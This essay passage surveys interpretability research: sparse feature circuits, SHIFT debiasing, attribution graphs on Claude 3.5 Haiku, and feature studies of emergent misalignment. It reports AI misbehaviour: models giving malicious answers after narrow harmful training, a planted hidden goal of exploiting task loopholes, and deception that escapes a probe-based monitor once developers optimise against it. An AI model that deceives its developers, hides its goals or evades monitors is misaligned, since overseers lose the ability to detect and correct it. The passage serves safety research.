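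These results suggest that a defender of catalogues should answer the objection about coverage by saying that the coverage needed depends on the researcher's goal. An incomplete catalogue is enough for a researcher looking for surprises, because one unexpected feature that passes a causal test is a discovery. Ruling something out requires far more coverage. If 97% of a model's concepts are missing, failing to find one for deception is almost no evidence that the model has none. The third premise is therefore reasonable for exploration, but not yet for the kind of scan that Amodei wants.

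### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The announcement by Nanda's team restarted an argument about whether researchers should still try to understand networks completely. The two positions are called pragmatic and ambitious, and this division only partly matches the one between forward and reverse strategies. Much ambitious work explains one chosen behaviour at a time, which is a forward strategy, while Nanda's team still uses dictionary features to look for things it would not have predicted.

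*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the team's disappointment with full reverse engineering. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Modern systems also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which makes their algorithms far more complicated than those behind a single prediction. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. The team thinks others should judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, but does not argue that they should stop doing it.

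Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defence of the ambitious programme. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is secretly working against its developers may act just like one that isn't. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different from today's.

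Gao's evidence of progress is that his team has explained behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons instead of 26 heads of 64 channels each. The team also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activity over general text instead of over prompts for the same task. However, it trained new models to have simpler connections, while the GPT-2 researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. Until someone extends it, the results show only that researchers can build more readable networks, not that they can read the ones people actually use. He also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding his field can devise.

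A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model that might change the answer. The commenter asked how aiming for good but imperfect answers would differ from pragmatic work. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods may stop working once developers rely on them. For example, if a probe detects deception and developers keep adjusting the model until the probe no longer detects any, they may have taught the model to deceive in a way that the probe can't detect. A researcher who understood where the deception came from might be able to remove its cause.

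Deeper understanding has the advantage described in the reply, even when it is incomplete. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want a mathematical account of how networks learn that deliberately leaves out most details, because an account that included every detail would be as complex as the networks themselves. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other.

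Other critics worry about how proxy tasks affect research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. This is a fair argument against demanding a plan for every project, although such examples leave out the curious people whose work led nowhere. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers have a number to improve, they work on improving it instead of understanding the model. Nanda's team partly agrees, and gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a badly chosen test but miss real deception.

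*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes getting around the dispute by training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only this list answers questions about the model. The list is a kind of catalogue, but it is useful only if it helps predict behaviour. Several earlier studies combined the two strategies without training such an assistant.

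### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits made of dictionary features instead of attention heads. They studied the small model Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

In the component-first step, they obtained a dictionary for each part of the model, with no particular behaviour in mind. They then took the behaviour-first step of choosing a task, such as matching a verb to its subject. For this task, they paired phrases that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The boy near the teacher" and "The boys near the teacher", and measured how much more likely the model was to predict "has" than "have". They estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, using ten points between the two phrases, instead of testing connections one at a time as ACDC does.

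The team added each dictionary's reconstruction error as an extra component. About 100 components then accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. Explaining half the behaviour with neurons instead took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison is biased towards the features, because one error component can carry a lot of information that nobody can interpret. Removing the error components severely reduced the circuits' performance, so the features alone did not capture everything important.

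The team then returned to individual components and examined what each feature in a small circuit responded to. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", some features detected whether the main noun was singular, others detected the beginning or end of the phrase between the noun and the verb, and others made the matching verb more likely. This turned a list of important parts into an algorithm that a person can follow. However, to keep the circuits small enough to read, the team accepted a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both models, which means the circuits account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

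### Removing features a classifier should not use

The study's most useful result came from examining the features in a circuit and deciding which ones should not be there. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could therefore label every biography correctly by detecting gender, and no score on those data could reveal the mistake.

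Their method, called SHIFT, went as follows:

1. Find the features that the classifier relies on for its accuracy. This step was behaviour-first and gave 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Look at what each feature responds to and which words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to a person's profession. This step was component-first. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant.
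3. Set those features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still off.

They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In this table, "worst group" is a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it did worst on. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
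|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the classifiers did almost as well as those trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The component-first step corrected a mistake that the behaviour-first step could not have detected, because features for gender and profession both improve accuracy on the training data. A circuit search therefore keeps both, but a person reading the features can tell them apart.

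Turning off random features is a weak control, since a random feature from a large dictionary may have little to do with biographies. For a better comparison, the team used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias and ablated as many neurons as it had removed features. Worst-group accuracy rose only to 41.5% in Pythia and fell to 5.6% in Gemma, because the same neurons also helped to identify professions. Another method, which classifies each biography by how closely it matches a list of concepts, reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Gemma, which was better than SHIFT before retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

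The method still depends on someone knowing that gender should not matter and recognising it in a feature's examples. This is easy with gender, but a classifier that relied on an unfamiliar property of the text might have features that nobody would think to remove.

### Letting a program choose the behaviours

Marks and colleagues also tried to find behaviours without relying on a person to think of them. They took many passages from a large text collection, each with the token that came next, and automatically grouped predictions that seemed to depend on similar parts of Pythia-70M. One way to group predictions is to compare how training on each one would change the model's weights. They then searched for a circuit for each group and found thousands.

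One group contained sequences that continue with the next number or letter, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". It looked like a single behaviour, but the features in its circuit showed that the grouping had combined two mechanisms. Some features promoted the next item in a sequence wherever the sequence occurred. Others responded to repeated patterns. For example, if "A" had earlier come before "3", they promoted "3" when "A" appeared again.

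This answers the objection about unforeseen behaviours better than reading outputs by hand does, because nobody has to notice anything odd before the search begins. But the researchers describe evaluating such groups as an open problem, and they ran the program on only one very small model. The groups also came from predicting ordinary text, so they would not include a behaviour that appears only when a model is acting as an assistant.

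### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one another and to the answer on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) developed the method on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

They began with the components, training 30 million features to imitate the model's feedforward blocks. Replacing the blocks with these features produced a "replacement model", which kept the original model's attention patterns and included error terms for what the features missed. They then started from a behaviour. They chose a prompt, traced the answer back through the features that contributed to it, and discarded the minor ones. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

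For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, alongside a more direct route. The researchers tested this path in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, although the direct route may also contribute.

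The tests in the original model were necessary because the replacement model may reach the same answer in a different way. Some tests were less informative than others because the technique fixes the activity of earlier layers, so some of the predicted effects on features in those layers were bound to appear. The researchers regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also chose labels and groups before measuring the effects, which kept them from adjusting the explanation to fit the results.

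The features showed that the model planned its rhyme before writing the line, which the researchers had not expected. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it finished the couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. Suppressing the two features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the last word, but the same change at other positions had no effect. A researcher who looked only at the finished poem could not have distinguished planning from improvisation, because both produce a rhyme.

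Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word. The published cases are successes, so they show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work in these ways but not how often it does. Even in those cases, the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

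### Features behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in other narrow subjects can have the same effect.

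*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers looked for the cause. Their search was behaviour-first, but it used a catalogue of features from component-first work. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on the original GPT-4o's activity as it processed general training text. They ran the model before and after the harmful training and selected the features whose activity had changed most. Then they steered with these features to see which affected the model's behaviour.

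The steering step corrected the selection step, since harmful training can make a feature more active without that feature causing any of the bad answers. Of the features the researchers tested, number 10 was the most effective at making the original model misaligned.

They then studied feature 10. In the general training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations with a chat model, it responded to attempts to get round the model's safety training, most strongly to those that asked the model to play a different character. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. This component-first step changed the explanation by linking training on code to a feature for a kind of speaker. This suggests that the training made the model act more like such a character in general. The finding also supports the argument that one catalogue can help answer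 many questions, since the autoencoder had learned this feature before anyone trained the misaligned models.

The features that had become more active gave an incomplete picture. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports on the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Several of them could make a misaligned model behave well again when the researchers added them back at every token, each at 0.4 times the typical size of the running total. Subtracting these features from the original model was much less effective. Many of those that best repaired a misaligned model had only a limited ability to make the original one misaligned.

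This difference has at least two possible explanations. The original model may have several helpful features that back one another up, so turning one down does little. Or adding a helpful feature may push any model towards good behaviour, whether or not losing that feature caused the problem. A successful rescue does not distinguish between these explanations. To test for backups, the researchers could turn down several of the helpful features at once.

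Selecting features by how much their activity changed can also miss an important feature whose activity changed only a little. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) later used attribution, which ranks features by their estimated effect on the output.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A researcher auditing a model often has no behaviour to start from. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, one team deliberately trained a problem into a model, and other teams had to work out what it was. Amodei gives the example of a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. He reports that several of the other teams succeeded, and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

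Dictionary features suit this kind of search because the investigators do not know which prompts would reveal the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists finding a hidden goal among the tasks where features have proved useful. Looking through features for something suspicious is component-first work. It produces only a lead, because a feature for loopholes might be active when the model is just reading about them. To find out whether the model has a goal of exploiting loopholes, the investigator then has to predict when it would exploit one and check whether it does, which is behaviour-first work.

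Unlike most interpretability experiments, this one had a known correct answer, so researchers could check explanations against it instead of relying on how plausible they sounded. But it differed from a real audit because the investigators knew that something was wrong with the model, so their success does not show how often they would raise a false alarm about a normal one. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Amodei's account also does not separate the effect of the interpretability tools from that of other methods, such as talking to the model.

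### Matching the starting point to the question

In these studies, researchers mostly changed direction when their current step could not answer a question they had reached. The table gives a reasonable starting point for some common questions and the mistake to watch for.

| Question | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a model produce a known behaviour? | The behaviour | The answer depends on the prompts and the type of ablation, and may leave out backups |
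| How can developers detect or reduce a known behaviour? | The behaviour, with simple methods such as probes and steering vectors | The method may work on the test but not on the real problem |
| What does this neuron or feature do? | The component | The label may fit only the strongest examples, or the tests may miss its main role |
| Is a model doing something that nobody has thought to test? | A catalogue of features, followed by tests of behaviour | The relevant feature may be missing, and most leads will go nowhere |
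| Is a classifier right for the wrong reasons? | Its accuracy, followed by a reading of each feature it relies on | The reader may not recognise an irrelevant feature |
| Why did further training change a model's behaviour? | The behaviour, using features compared before and after training | The features that changed most may not be the causes |
| Is a model free of hidden goals? | Both, by separate teams if possible | Finding nothing is weak evidence while the catalogue and the tests are incomplete |
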